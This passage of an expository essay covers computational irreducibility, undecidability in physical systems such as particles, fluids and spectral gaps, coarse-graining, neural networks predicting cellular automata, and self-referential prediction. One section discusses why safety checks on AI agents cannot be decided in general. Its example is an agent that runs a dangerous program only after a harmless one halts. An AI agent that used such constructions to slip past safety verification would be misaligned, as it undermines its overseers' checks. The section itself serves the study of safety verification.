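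Larger savings depend on repetition. The Hashlife algorithm, which Bill Gosper published in 1984, exploits repetition in Conway's Game of Life, where a cell can affect only its immediate neighbours in one step. A block of 16 by 16 cells therefore determines the state of its central 8 by 8 cells four steps later. Hashlife stores each distinct block once, together with this future centre, and looks up the result whenever the block reappears.

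To process a block twice as wide, it divides the block into nine overlapping blocks of the smaller size and finds their centres four steps later. It then joins those centres into four new blocks and advances each by another four steps, which gives the centre of the large block after eight steps. Doubling the width doubles the jump, so a block about four million cells wide allows a jump of about a million steps.

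Hashlife is very fast on a glider gun, a pattern that emits a new glider every 30 steps, because the same blocks keep recurring, so doubling the number of steps adds little work. In a pattern that looks random, large blocks rarely recur, and Hashlife can be slower than plain simulation because it uses time and memory to store blocks it never reuses.

A shortcut can also appear late in a run. Langton's ant walks on a grid of white and black squares. It turns left on a white square and right on a black one, then changes the square's colour and moves on. Starting from an all-white grid, it wanders apparently at random for about 10,000 steps, then begins to repeat a 104-step pattern that carries it away in a straight line. Zwirn lists the ant as a candidate for irreducibility, but from this start, simulating the first 10,000 or so steps and doing some simple arithmetic is enough to find its position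 at step one billion.

### Saving memory instead of time

A long computation doesn't necessarily need much memory. In *Simulating Time With Square-Root Space*, Williams (2025) proved that any computation that takes t steps on a multitape Turing machine can be redone with memory proportional to √(t log t). The previous general bound, from the 1970s, was t/log t. For a trillion steps, ignoring constant factors, the bound falls from about 25 billion units of memory to about 6 million.

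Williams divides the run into blocks of b steps. The outcome of each block depends on the outcomes of a few earlier blocks, which in turn depend on others, so the final result is at the top of a tree about t/b levels high. The obvious way to evaluate the tree is to store about b bits for every level, which adds up to about t bits. In 2024 James Cook and Ian Mertz found a method that needs only about b bits for the whole tree, plus about log b bits for each level. The total is about b + (t/b) log b, which is smallest when b is about √(t log t).

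The method saves memory by doing far more work, so it is not a shortcut. With Cook and Mertz's procedure, its running time grows exponentially with b. Later work has improved the procedure. Asadi and Cleve's *Polynomial-Time Almost Log-Space Tree Evaluation by Catalytic Pebbling* (2026) gives an algorithm that evaluates such trees in almost logarithmic memory and in time polynomial in the size of the full tree, including the tables that describe its functions. *Catalytic Tree Evaluation From Matching Vectors* (2026) shows that Williams's simulation needs less free memory if it borrows memory that already holds other data and restores that data afterwards.

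Williams's theorem also gives a new lower bound on time. If every problem solvable with s units of memory could be solved in substantially fewer than s² steps, the simulation would solve all of them with substantially less than s units of memory. That is impossible, because a diagonal argument like the one for time shows that more memory lets computers solve more problems. So deciding whether a given program halts within a given amount of memory takes nearly n² steps on a multitape machine. This result is unconditional, but it again concerns programs in general rather than any particular physical rule.

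### Where the number of steps matters

Cryptographers have found a practical use for computations that seem to have no shortcut. In 1996 Ron Rivest, Adi Shamir and David Wagner proposed time-lock puzzles, which hide a message until somebody has done a long series of calculations. The calculations are the repeated squarings modulo pq from Wolfram's 1985 example, and only the puzzle's creator knows the primes p and q needed to skip to the end. Each squaring needs the result of the one before, so the series can't be split among many computers.

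Rivest published a puzzle called LCS35 in 1999. It required about 80 trillion squarings, and he expected it to take 35 years, allowing for faster computers. Bernard Fabrot, a Belgian programmer, solved it in April 2019 after running one ordinary processor core for about three and a half years. A team led by Simon Peffers finished soon afterwards, using specialised hardware that took about two months. Both did all the squarings without a shortcut, as Rivest intended, but he had misjudged how quickly people would be able to do each one. No one has proved that someone who doesn't know p and q has to do the squarings.

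The no-fast-forwarding theorem, published by Dominic Berry and colleagues in 2007, proves that shortcuts are impossible in a restricted setting in quantum physics. It concerns Hamiltonians, the mathematical rules that determine how quantum systems change. No general method, even on a quantum computer, can simulate every Hamiltonian for a time t using substantially fewer than t look-ups of the rule's details.

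The proof hides N bits in the rule for a particle that moves along a two-lane track. The particle changes lanes wherever the hidden bit is 1. It reaches the end after a time proportional to N, and its lane then shows whether the number of 1s is odd or even. A quantum computer needs at least N/2 look-ups to determine this, so it can't simulate the journey with many fewer. The difficulty comes from having to read N unknown bits, so the argument doesn't apply to Rule 30 started from a single black cell, which has no hidden bits.

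Many quantum systems can be fast-forwarded. A single spin in a steady magnetic field returns to the same state at regular intervals, so a forecaster can divide the time by the period and keep only the remainder. For some systems of particles that don't interact, a calculation done once gives the state at any later time with little extra work. Yosi Atia and Dorit Aharonov pointed out in 2017 that Shor's quantum factoring algorithm also relies on fast-forwarding, because it uses repeated squaring to skip through a long series of multiplications. A large enough quantum computer could use it to find p and q and then solve a puzzle like LCS35 without doing the 80 trillion squarings.

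## When is the future of a physical system undecidable?

The lower bounds proved so far concern how long a prediction takes. Some questions about physical systems are undecidable, which means no algorithm can answer every instance, even with unlimited time. Physicists and mathematicians usually prove this by constructing a system that acts as a computer and applying a theorem about computer programs.

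### The halting theorem

Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every program and input, whether that program eventually halts. The proof works like the one for the time hierarchy theorem, but without the time limit. If a program H could decide the question, we could write a program D that takes the text of any program M and uses H to find out whether M halts when given its own text. If M would halt, D runs forever, and if M would run forever, D halts. Given its own text, D would halt exactly when it doesn't halt, which is a contradiction, so H cannot exist.

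Anyone can confirm that a program halts by running it until it does, so the hard part is confirming that a program never will.

Rice's theorem extends the result to any question about a program's behaviour, rather than its code, whose answer is yes for some programs and no for others. No algorithm can answer such a question correctly for every program. For example, suppose a checker could always tell whether a program ever prints the word "fire". To find out whether M halts, one could use the checker on a program that runs M without printing M's output and then prints "fire". That program prints "fire" only if M halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem, which is impossible.

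### A particle that computes

If a physical system can simulate a universal computer, some region of its possible states corresponds to the computer having halted. An algorithm that could always tell whether the system ever enters that region would solve the halting problem, so no such algorithm exists.

In *Unpredictability and Undecidability in Dynamical Systems*, Moore (1990) showed how a single moving particle can simulate a Turing machine. The particle bounces among curved mirrors and repeatedly crosses a flat surface, and the point where it crosses encodes the machine's whole state. The digits of one coordinate represent the symbols on one side of the machine's head, and the digits of the other coordinate represent those on the other side. Moving the tape one place stretches one coordinate and shrinks the other, which pairs of parabolic mirrors can do. Each combination of digits near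 the head has its own set of mirrors, which changes those digits according to the machine's rules. The design needs only finitely many mirrors, and softening them turns the device into a smooth force field.

It is undecidable whether the particle ever enters the halting region, even if its starting coordinates are exact fractions. It is also undecidable whether its path ever repeats and whether its motion is chaotic.

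The number-doubling process in Wolfram's 1985 paper, an example of ordinary chaos, only shifts digits, so someone with exact data can find the tenth digit after a million steps by looking up digit 1,000,010 of the starting number. Each step in Moore's system may also rewrite some digits, depending on their values, and there is no general way to jump ahead. Moore identified this lack of a general shortcut with Wolfram's computational irreducibility. He called his examples "somewhat contrived", but thought that something similar might happen when three bodies move under one another's gravity.

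Miranda and Ramos (2025), in *Two-Dimensional Billiards Are Turing Complete*, simplified the device to one particle on a flat table with fixed walls. Moore had suspected that systems this simple could not support universal computation. Theirs does, but the walls of the table need infinitely many small wiggles.

### Fluids

The path of a particle in a flowing liquid can also be undecidable. *Constructing Turing complete Euler flows in dimension 3* (Cardona, Miranda and colleagues, 2020) describes a steady flow of an ideal fluid, which has no viscosity, in a curved three-dimensional space called a 3-sphere. A particle carried by the fluid enters a chosen region exactly when a given Turing machine halts. Although the fluid's velocity at every point is known and never changes, no algorithm can always determine whether the fluid will eventually carry the particle into that region.

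The team adjusted the geometry of the space to make the construction work. *Towards a Fluid computer* (2024) outlines a later version that works in ordinary flat space. This version tolerates small disturbances only if they fade quickly enough with distance. *Turing universality of the incompressible Euler equations and a conjecture of Moore* (Cardona, Miranda and Peralta-Salas, 2021) covers a fluid whose flow changes over time, and its construction needed a space with up to about 10^35 dimensions.

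Real fluids are viscous. Dyhr, González-Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Turing complete Navier-Stokes steady states via cosymplectic geometry*, found steady flows that compute at any viscosity. They chose flows for which the viscous term in the equations is exactly zero, so friction does not disrupt the computation. They too had to deform the geometry of the space, usually by more than a small amount.

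OpenAI's models removed that requirement in October 2026, but an outside force has to stir their fluid. *What the Machine Invented* (2026), a survey of the mathematics that OpenAI released that month, describes a viscous fluid that starts at rest in a flat box whose opposite faces are joined. The force settles into a fixed pattern after a short time, and a marked particle then enters a certain region if and only if a chosen machine halts. To find the force, one picks a flow that does the computation and then calculates what force would produce it. Because the computation is built into the force, the result doesn't suggest that fluids compute when left alone.

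### The spectral gap

The spectral gap of a quantum material is the difference between its lowest possible energy and the next lowest. A material is gapped if this difference stays above some fixed amount as the sample grows, and gapless if the energies just above the lowest merge into a continuous range. In *Undecidability of the Spectral Gap*, Cubitt, Perez-Garcia and Wolf (2015) proved that no algorithm can always determine whether a material is gapped or gapless from a description of the forces between its particles.

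The original proof was for materials in two or more dimensions. Johannes Bausch and colleagues extended it in 2020 to a chain of particles, and Castilla-Castellano and Lucia (2026), in *Instability of the undecidable behavior of the spectral gap in 1D*, explain how that version works:

1. The chain's lowest-energy state encodes the history of a computation.
2. Special marker states divide the chain into segments, and each segment runs its own copy of the computation.
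3. If the computation halts, a segment just long enough for it to finish lowers the total energy by a tiny amount. A long chain fits many such segments. The reductions add up and make the material gapless.
4. If the computation never halts, no segment gives a reduction, and the gap stays at 1 or more.

A chain too short for the computation to finish looks gapped whether or not the computation would finish on a longer one. Measuring longer and longer chains may therefore never settle the question, because the gap could disappear at a length nobody has tested.

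Cubitt and colleagues also proved that for any consistent set of mathematical axioms that a program can list, there are particular materials for which the axioms do not settle whether there is a gap. This limit is on proof rather than computation. For each such material, either the program "print yes" or the program "print no" gives the right answer, but no one could prove which from those axioms.

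### What the constructions need

David Wolpert of the Santa Fe Institute, who studies the limits of knowledge, called limits of this kind "inviolable" in a Quanta Magazine article (2025). They are inviolable only for systems that meet the theorems' assumptions.

One assumption behind these results is unlimited memory, since a Turing machine may need any amount of tape before it halts. Moore's particle stores the tape in the digits of its position, so its position has to be exact. On a table one metre wide, the 33rd binary digit corresponds to a distance about the size of an atom, so the particle would run out of usable tape after a few dozen cells on each side of the head. The spectral gap construction stores its tape along the chain, and a cellular automaton stores it along the row, so both need unlimited size but not infinitely precise positions.

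The other assumption is unlimited time. All these questions are about whether something ever happens, or what a material is like in the limit of infinite size. Whether Moore's particle will enter the region by Tuesday is decidable, because a computer can simulate its motion until Tuesday and check. A computer can usually simulate continuous systems such as fluids up to a fixed time, to any chosen accuracy, if it has accurate enough starting data.

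If a deterministic system has finite memory, it is decidable whether the system will ever reach a given state. With M bits of memory, the system must start to repeat within 2^M steps, as an automaton on a ring of cells does, so any state it hasn't reached by then it will never reach. But 300 bits allow about 2 × 10^90 states, more than the number of atoms in the observable universe, so running the system that long is often impossible in practice.

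Engineers want to know whether a system will stay near its resting point forever if it starts nearby, and whether it will return there from any starting point. *Lyapunov stability of polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves that no algorithm answers the first question for every system whose equations are polynomials. *Global asymptotic stability of homogeneous polynomial vector fields is undecidable* (2026) proves the same for the second. Engineers can still prove that some systems are stable, for example by finding an energy-like quantity that always falls until the system comes to rest.

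### What noise changes

Small disturbances can destroy these constructions. In the spectral gap chain, each segment lowers the energy by an amount that shrinks extremely fast as segments get longer. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia add an arbitrarily small fixed energy penalty to each marker. Beyond a certain segment length, the penalty exceeds the energy saved, so a computation that needs longer segments does not affect the gap. A computer can then determine whether the chain has a gap by checking chains up to that length. This result holds for one particular disturbance of the one-dimensional chain. Castilla-Castellano and Lucia regard the two-dimensional case as unclear, because it relies on a rigid tiling pattern that a simple change probably would not disrupt.

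In some systems with finitely many dimensions and a bounded range of states, even long-run statistics, such as the share of time spent in a given region, are uncomputable. *Noise vs computational intractability in dynamics* (Braverman, Grigo and Rojas, 2012) proves that adding random noise makes these statistics computable to any accuracy, for almost every noise level ε. At every step, the noisy system follows its rule and then jumps to a random point within a distance ε of where the rule would have put it.

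This is because Moore's particle can store a long tape only if very small differences in its position affect its motion many steps later, and the random jumps added by noise erase those differences. The jumps also spread each steady pattern of behaviour over an area at least as large as a ball of radius ε. Only finitely many such areas fit into a bounded space, and an algorithm can find them by dividing the space into smaller and smaller cells.

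Calculating the statistics is then like working out how often players land on each square of a board game, using the chance of moving from each square to every other instead of following any particular game. For systems with a single steady pattern and a rule that is quick to compute, Braverman and colleagues give a method whose running time is polynomial in 1/α, where α is the permitted error. Each extra digit of accuracy therefore multiplies the running time by a constant factor. If the noise follows a bell curve and the rule is mathematically well behaved, digits finer than the noise itself take much less computation.

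The result covers the system's statistics, not its exact trajectory, which noise makes harder to predict because nobody knows the random jumps in advance. Braverman and colleagues compare this with weather forecasting, where forecasters may not know whether it will rain on Wednesday but can give a good estimate of the range of temperatures for a date next year. The computed statistics describe the noisy system and may differ from those of the same system without noise.

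Even when a system's future is computable, computing it can take a long time. The running time depends on the noise level ε, and a system with very little noise can still do a lot of computing. Braverman and colleagues estimate that a system with noise of size ε has roughly log(1/ε) bits of working memory. With noise of one part in 10^30, that is about 100 bits, enough for about 10^30 distinguishable states.

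Digital computers can compute despite noise because engineers design them to correct small errors. To act as a true Turing machine, though, a computer would need unlimited storage, and Braverman and colleagues' conjecture that uncomputable behaviour does not survive noise covers only finite-dimensional systems. *Space-bounded Church-Turing thesis and computational tractability of closed systems* (2019) proves that noise also makes long-run statistics computable in some infinite-dimensional systems.

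Whether a system ever reaches a given state is decidable if the system is robust, meaning that sufficiently small disturbances never change the answer. An algorithm can run two searches side by side, one of which must succeed. The first simulates the system and stops if it reaches the target. The second looks for a level of disturbance at which the target is still out of reach, which it can check using a finite grid of states. Blanc (2026), in *PSPACE-Completeness of the Reachability Relation of Robust Dynamical Systems*, proves that the question can still be PSPACE-complete when the disturbances that matter are no smaller than 2^(−q(n)), where n is the size of the input and q is a polynomial. The problem may therefore remain intractable in the worst case.

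### Can a program be checked for harm?

Rice's theorem also appears in arguments about AI safety. Whether a program causes harm is a question about its behaviour, so no algorithm can answer it correctly for every program. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (Franco and Gershenson, 2026) applies this to AI agents, which combine a language model with a computer that runs the programs the model requests. It describes an agent that runs a harmless program and then, if that program halts, a dangerous one. Deciding whether such an agent is safe means deciding whether the first program halts. If the agent's memory and running time are bounded, the question is decidable but PSPACE-complete.

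These theorems apply to a checker that must give a correct yes or no for every program. A checker that may also return "don't know" can be right whenever it gives a verdict. Someone who runs only the programs it approves is then protected, although some harmless programs are rejected too. In the example above, the checker could reject every agent except those whose first program it can prove runs forever, since the dangerous program then never starts.

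Programmers can also write programs that are easy to check. A program always halts if each of its instructions does and all its loops repeat a fixed number of times. A program that has no access to a network cannot send messages over one, whatever it computes. These restrictions make programs less flexible, and such guarantees are much harder to give for an agent that may run any code.

One pass through a large language model's network is a bounded computation, as Franco and Gershenson note, so questions about its output are decidable in principle. Rice's theorem therefore does not explain why a model on its own is hard to verify. In practice, verification is hard because the model has so many possible inputs and harm has no exact definition.

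## Can an irreducible process still be predicted in outline?

A forecaster rarely needs every detail of a future state. Traffic planners, for example, want to know where jams will form and have little use for each car's exact position. Computational irreducibility concerns the full state after n steps, so a process with no shortcut to that state may still have a shortcut to a useful summary of it.

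The physicists Israeli and Goldenfeld tested this on the 256 elementary cellular automata in *On computational irreducibility and the predictability of complex physical systems* (2004). They used coarse-graining, which replaces a detailed state with a summary that has fewer variables. *Coarse-graining of cellular automata, emergence, and the predictability of complex systems* (2006) gives their fuller account.

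### Summaries with rules of their own

Israeli and Goldenfeld divide the row into blocks of N cells and choose a projection, a table that turns each possible block into one coarse cell. At least two different blocks must map to the same coarse value, so the projection always discards information. They then look for a rule for the coarse cells. For every starting row, running the original automaton for N steps and then applying the projection must give exactly the same result as applying the projection first and then running the coarse rule for one step. If they find such a rule, anyone who needs only the coarse row can run that rule instead of the original automaton, with 1/N as many cells and 1/N as many steps.

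Rule 146 is simple enough to check by hand. A cell becomes black if the three cells above it are 001, 100 or 111, where 1 means black, and a pattern that starts from a random row keeps looking random. A coarse-grained version groups the cells into blocks of three and treats each block as one coarse cell, which is black only if all three of its cells are black.

1. Suppose three neighbouring cells are black after one step. Each has 001, 100 or 111 above it, and neighbouring triples share two cells.
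2. If the first triple were 001, the next would start with 01, and no triple that does so gives black. If the first were 100, the next would have to be 001, and the third would then start with 01. So the first triple is 111, the others must be too, and all five cells above were black.
3. By the same argument, five black cells need seven above them, and seven need nine. A block is therefore solid black after three steps only if it and both neighbouring blocks were solid black at the start. Nine black cells do always leave three.

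So a coarse cell becomes black only when it and both its neighbours are black. This is Rule 128, which has an easy shortcut. A cell is black after t steps exactly when the 2t+1 cells centred on it were all black at the start.

Israeli and Goldenfeld found valid coarse-grainings for 240 of the 256 rules, including Rule 110, which is universal. They found none for the other 16, which are Rules 30, 45, 106 and 154 and their mirror images and colour reversals. Rule 154 belongs to class 2, whose patterns are simple, so failure to find a coarse-graining is not a sign of irreducibility.

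The physicists suspect that they failed on these 16 only because they lacked computing power. Blocks of four cells can be projected onto two colours in 65,534 ways, excluding the two that make every block the same colour, and blocks of five in about 4.3 billion ways. The physicists checked all the two-colour projections only for blocks of up to four cells. For larger blocks they used another search, which merges two block types and then makes any further mergers the test requires.

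### What the summaries leave out

A summary can pass the test and still be almost useless. Under Rule 146, a solid black stretch loses a cell at each end every step, and no new stretch of three or more ever forms. The longest black stretch in a random row of a million cells is usually about 20 cells, so after about ten steps no solid black blocks remain. From then on the coarse forecast is white everywhere, which is correct but gives almost no information about the random-looking pattern that continues in the individual cells.

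The result for Rule 110 is weaker than it sounds. Israeli and Goldenfeld call one of its coarse-grainings trivial. This coarse-graining makes a block of five cells black if the block is 01010 and white otherwise. Rule 110 can never produce 01010, so the coarse row is entirely white after one step.

Their other coarse-grainings of Rule 110 keep most of the block types. With blocks of six cells, they could reduce the 64 types only to 63. With blocks of 12, they eliminated 1,131 of 4,096. The differences they removed have no lasting effect, so the coarse automata retain all of Rule 110's long-run behaviour and are no easier to predict in general.

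Israeli and Goldenfeld got a more informative summary from a universal automaton with 14 colours that Jürgen Albert and Karel Culik designed. Albert and Culik had left some entries in the rule table open, and Israeli and Goldenfeld filled them with "keep the present colour". With those entries filled, a summary with four colours that never change shows where three kinds of persistent structure are, though it omits more complicated activity.

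Rule 184, a simple model of traffic, has a summary that could be useful. Each black cell is a car that moves right whenever the next cell is empty. Grouping the cells in pairs and recording only whether each pair holds zero, one or two cars gives a valid three-colour automaton that shows empty road, flowing traffic and jams.

Israeli and Goldenfeld also argue that nearly every automaton has some valid summary at a large enough scale. The rule for blocks of N cells has a table with 2^(3N) entries, but all of them follow from the eight entries of the original rule, so the table has many regularities. In tests on thousands of randomly generated rules, they found valid summaries more often as the tables became more regular. They have not proved the claim, and some of the successes were trivial ones in which a certain block never occurs. The process also determines which summaries are valid, so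 a planner may not find one that is useful for their goal.

### Why large numbers help

Israeli and Goldenfeld's test requires exact agreement, but many useful forecasts are statistical. The standard example is a gas. *Prediction* (2010) notes that the path of an air molecule in an office becomes unpredictable after a few collisions. The air pressure in the same office is still easy to predict.

If each of N molecules is equally likely to be in the left or right half of a box, independently of the others, the number on the left averages N/2 and typically differs from this by about √N/2. As a share of the average, the fluctuation is 1/√N, which is 10% for 100 molecules but less than one part in a trillion for the more than 10^25 molecules in a cubic metre of air. Pressure is steady for the same reason, since it is the combined effect of a vast number of impacts on the walls. A forecaster can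 calculate it from little more than the number of molecules, the volume and the temperature.

Rule 30 also seems to have predictable statistics, although it resists exact coarse-graining. Almost exactly half of the first billion cells in its centre column are black.

Averaging works much less well when the parts influence one another. If every pair of contributions has correlation ρ, the variance of their average never falls below ρ times the variance of a single contribution, however many there are. With a correlation of 0.01, the average still fluctuates a tenth as much as one contribution. A bank with a million customers can still face a run, because customers watch one another when deciding whether to withdraw their savings.

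### When the average depends on a computation

A large-scale quantity can also depend on a computation. If an engineer wires a lamp to light only when a certain program prints 1, the brightness of the room depends on the program's output. Averaging over more photons doesn't help predict the brightness.

*More Really is Different* (2008) turns this idea into a theorem about the Ising model, a grid of tiny magnets that each point up or down. The forces between the magnets can make the grid's lowest-energy arrangement record the run of a universal automaton, with live cells pointing up. The automaton's starting state is chosen so that one result of the computation releases gliders that make live cells multiply, and another does not. The average magnetisation therefore depends on the result, so no algorithm can calculate it for every such grid.

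Physicists often study large systems by coarse-graining them repeatedly, a method called renormalisation. *Uncomputably Complex Renormalisation Group Flows* (2021) applies it to the material that Cubitt and colleagues used to prove the spectral gap undecidable. A computer can carry out each round of coarse-graining efficiently, but no algorithm can always determine where the rounds will lead.

It can even be undecidable whether a system settles into thermal equilibrium, the condition in which quantities such as temperature and pressure describe it well. Naoto Shiraishi and Keiji Matsumoto proved this for quantum systems in the limit of infinite size, and *The Complexity of Thermalization in Finite Quantum Systems* (2025) starts from their result. *Prestatability in the Macroscopic Limit* (2026) constructs a system for which one could list all the relevant large-scale descriptions in advance,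 but no algorithm can always determine which of them will matter.

These proofs rely on engineered systems of unlimited size, and noise can destroy such constructions. The lamp needs neither unlimited size nor perfect precision, so it is the more realistic obstacle for a planner, at least where computers control things the planner cares about.

### Pockets of reducibility

Wolfram accepts that irreducible processes are partly predictable. In his 2024 essay *Can AI Solve Science?*, he says that every such process contains infinitely many "pockets of computational reducibility", aspects that take limited effort to work out. He thinks science has succeeded largely by concentrating on these pockets, and that AI could help find more. But he expects scientists to keep meeting questions about nature that fall outside them.

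Rule 110 shows how a system could have endless pockets of reducibility that are of little use. At each scale they examined, Israeli and Goldenfeld found new blocks that the rule cannot produce after its first few steps, beyond those that simply contain smaller impossible blocks. Each gives a true and permanent prediction that the block will not appear after those steps. Leaving the impossible blocks out of the rule table for blocks of 21 cells reduces the table to about 3% of its full size, which saves some work but does not make the rule's distant future easy to calculate. So even if Wolfram is right that there are always more pockets to find, they may not include the prediction a planner needs.

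### Neural networks trained on cellular automata

Wolfram tested whether a neural network could find such pockets by itself. He trained one with 59 layers and about 800,000 parameters on 32 million examples of an automaton's behaviour, each 64 cells wide. Given the first half of a run, the network had to predict the rest. It was mostly right where the pattern was simple but often only "vaguely right" where it was complicated, and early errors made later predictions worse. More training helped, though the improvement seemed to be levelling off.

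Burtsev (2024), in *Learning Elementary Cellular Automata with Transformers*, tested how far ahead transformers, the kind of network behind most language models, could predict automata whose rules were absent from their training data. Given ten rows of 20 cells, a four-layer transformer predicted 96% of the cells in the next row correctly. Accuracy fell to 80% when it had to skip one row, and to below 75% when it had to skip two or three. Random guessing would give about 50%. Giving the network the rule made it nearly perfect at skipping one row, but its accuracy was still only about 75% when skipping two or three.

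Burtsev found that a transformer predicting several rows at once needed more layers to predict further ahead: 2 for one step, 4 for two, 7 for three and 10 for four. One would expect this if the network simulates the steps internally rather than using a shortcut.

Lee, McLeish and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Need Sleep?*, found a similar pattern with Rule 110. Their four-layer model read four unrelated rows of 24 cells, lost access to them, and then had to predict the first cell of each row after t steps. Its accuracy fell rapidly as t grew, although it had the same amount to remember. The results improved when the model processed each row several times before losing access to it. The training budget was fixed, so longer training might also have helped.

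A network of fixed depth does a fixed number of rounds of parallel computation, and predicting Rule 110 is P-complete. Most theorists therefore would not expect any such network of reasonable size to predict correctly, for every starting row, the row t steps later as t grows. This limit applies only to answers given in one pass, because a model that writes out the intermediate rows can do more rounds as t grows.

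Neural networks have become very good at learning a cellular automaton's rule. Guo and Liu (2026), in *Why Do Conventional World Models Fail to Learn Cellular Automata?*, showed networks eight frames of an 8 by 8 grid governed by an unfamiliar rule and asked for the next eight. A standard convolutional network, a type often used for images, got 96.3% of the cells right but predicted only 18.9% of the runs without an error. Each run has 512 cells to predict, so an error rate of one in a thousand would still put at least one error in about two runs in five if the errors were independent.

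Guo and Liu then built a small transformer that stores each situation it observes and what happened next. With 2,600 parameters, it completed every run correctly, while a standard transformer with 6.6 million parameters completed about half. *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen* (2026) reports that a transformer can work out rule-table entries missing from its training data. *On the Spatiotemporal Dynamics of Generalization in Neural Networks* (2026) describes a network that learns Rule 110 one step at a time.

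Guo and Liu's best networks still produce each frame from the one before, so they have learned to simulate the automaton rather than skip ahead. But failure to find a shortcut is only weak evidence that none exists, because their standard networks also failed at a task that a simple look-up method solves.

### Does irreducibility imply unpredictability?

In *Setting the Demons Loose* (2022), the philosopher Hamed Tabatabaei Ghomi considers several definitions of irreducibility and argues that each rules out only a very demanding kind of prediction. If irreducibility means that the halting problem applies, no single algorithm can answer every case, but different algorithms may still answer many cases. If it means that no method has a better growth rate than step-by-step simulation, the guarantee holds only for long enough runs, because a method with a worse growth rate can be faster on short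 ones. If it means that exact prediction is NP-hard (at least as hard as every problem in NP), a good approximation may still be quick to find.

He then points out that real predictions are never perfect, and that forecasters grade them. Under the Brier score, which meteorologists use, a forecaster who is always certain and right gets 0, and one who is always certain and wrong gets 2. If two forecasters are each right on 60% of days, the one who claims 60% confidence gets 0.48 and the one who claims 90% gets 0.66. Showing that nobody can get a perfect score leaves open how close they can come.

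Tabatabaei Ghomi mainly criticises a theory of emergence, the appearance of large-scale behaviour that seems not to follow from the parts. Mark Bedau and Philippe Huneman define emergent behaviour partly by the claim that only simulation can predict it, and they use irreducibility to explain why. Tabatabaei Ghomi argues that if prediction has to be perfect, every natural process is unpredictable, so the definition doesn't distinguish emergent behaviour from any other kind. If prediction can be approximate, irreducibility no longer guarantees that it will fail.

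Zwirn defends a version of the theory by separating surprise from irreducibility. A being that could run thousands of steps in its head might not be surprised by Langton's ant, but it would still have to run them. On this view, irreducibility is an objective property of the process, but it doesn't determine how much a particular observer can foresee.

A better reply is that a useful approximation may not exist either. Tabatabaei Ghomi writes that irreducibility, however defined, disappears in a coarse-grained view. His example is the reduction of Rule 110 to Rule 0, which turns every cell white. But that summary is trivial, since it establishes only that the pattern 01010 never appears. His argument shows that some irreducible processes can be predicted in outline, but it doesn't show that all of them can.

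Some questions also have no outline to predict. A cell in Rule 30's centre column is either black or white, and a forecaster who always gives each colour a 50% chance gets a Brier score of 0.5. Nobody knows how to do appreciably better for distant cells without running most of the simulation. If an engineer wired the lamp to such a cell, a planner could predict the room's temperature and air pressure accurately and still have no idea whether the lamp would be on.

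## Can a predictor foresee a world that contains it?

A lamp wired to a distant cell of Rule 30 is hard to predict because the computation takes so long. Other devices can be unpredictable even to a forecaster with unlimited computing power, because the forecast affects what they do.

In 1814 the French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knows all the forces in nature and the position of every object at one moment. If it could also analyse this information, he argued, it would see the future as clearly as the past. The argument assumes determinism, the view that the laws of nature and the complete state of the world at one time allow only one future. Laplace's intellect only observes the world, but a difficulty arises when a predictor is part of the world and has to announce what it foresees.

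### A box that does the opposite

*Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences* (Ismael, 2019) describes a box with a red light and a green light. Someone enters a prediction of which light it will flash, and the box flashes the other one. Philosophers call this a counterpredictive device. It needs only a simple circuit that reverses a signal, and it can be deterministic.

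Suppose a predictor knows everything about the present and must enter its forecast a minute before the box flashes. If it enters "red", the box flashes green, and if it enters "green", the box flashes red. Both entries are wrong, although the laws of nature fix what the box will do. Rummens and Cuypers (2009), in *Determinism and the Paradox of Predictability*, explain this by comparing the predictor with an observer outside the universe:

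1. The laws and the initial state of the universe fix the predictor's entry. Suppose the predictor enters "red" whenever its calculation fails to settle on an answer.
2. They also fix the box's flash. The box reverses the entry, so it flashes green.
3. The outside observer calculates both events and writes down "green". This is correct, and the note can't affect the box.
4. The predictor inside the universe must also make its entry match the flash. But the entry is one of the causes of the flash, and the box makes the two differ.

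Determinism is therefore consistent with a perfect predictor, as long as the prediction doesn't reach the box. Even the predictor inside the universe can work out that it will enter "red" and that the box will flash green. But it can't correctly announce that color to the box, because if it entered "green", the box would flash red.

A box that copied its input would cause no trouble, since either entry would be correct.

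### Scriven's avoider and the race to calculate

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in 1950 that no physical predictor can fully predict its own future, even in classical physics. According to Rummens and Cuypers, two of his three arguments are about a predictor's inability to hold a full description of itself. The third uses Gödel's incompleteness theorem to construct a mathematical question about the predictor's future information. The predictor can't tell in advance whether it will be able to answer that question. Rummens and Cuypers reply that a better predictor could respond to such questions with an error message, which it could easily predict.

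Donald MacKay applied the problem to human choice in a series of works from 1960 onwards. In *One Approach to the Necessary Conditions of Free Will*, Takács explains that MacKay imagined a brain that works like clockwork and a computer that predicts the decisions of the brain's owner. If the owner learns of a prediction, the brain changes, but the prediction was based on the brain as it was before. MacKay concluded that, until the owner decides, no single prediction is true for everyone. Rummens and Cuypers object that he counted a prediction as true only if it would stay true whether or not anyone revealed it. This test is too strict, because an announcement can be one of the causes of a decision.

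Scriven (1965), in *An Essential Unpredictability in Human Behavior*, tried to show that the difficulty remains even if the predictor keeps the prediction secret. He imagined an avoider who wants to falsify the prediction, knows all the predictor's information, and has enough computing power to repeat the calculation. The avoider works out the prediction and then does something else. Scriven concluded that the predictor's information must either contain a falsehood or imply no particular choice.

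In *Scriven on Human Unpredictability* (1966), David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied that Scriven's argument depends on a hidden assumption, which they called the Compatibility Premise, that the predictor and the avoider can both finish their calculations. The predictor has to work out the result of the avoider's calculation to predict it, and the avoider has to work out the result of the predictor's to escape. But if each must carry out the other's whole calculation and then at least one more step, each needs more steps than the other, which is impossible.

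Lewis and Richardson accept that for any avoider there could be a predictor with enough computing power, and for any predictor an avoider with enough. But it doesn't follow that both can have enough against each other, just as every number has a larger one but no two numbers are each larger than the other. If the predictor finishes its calculation and the avoider doesn't, the prediction succeeds. If the predictor can't finish, it has to guess. Scriven's argument still fails if the avoider has unlimited time, because the predictor could have unlimited time too, and then neither might ever finish.

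This is a good objection to Scriven's version, but it doesn't affect the box, which only has to reverse the prediction it receives and so needs hardly any computation. Rummens and Cuypers make the same point by setting a deadline for the prediction that leaves the other side time to respond, so a faster predictor has no advantage.

### What the later arguments add

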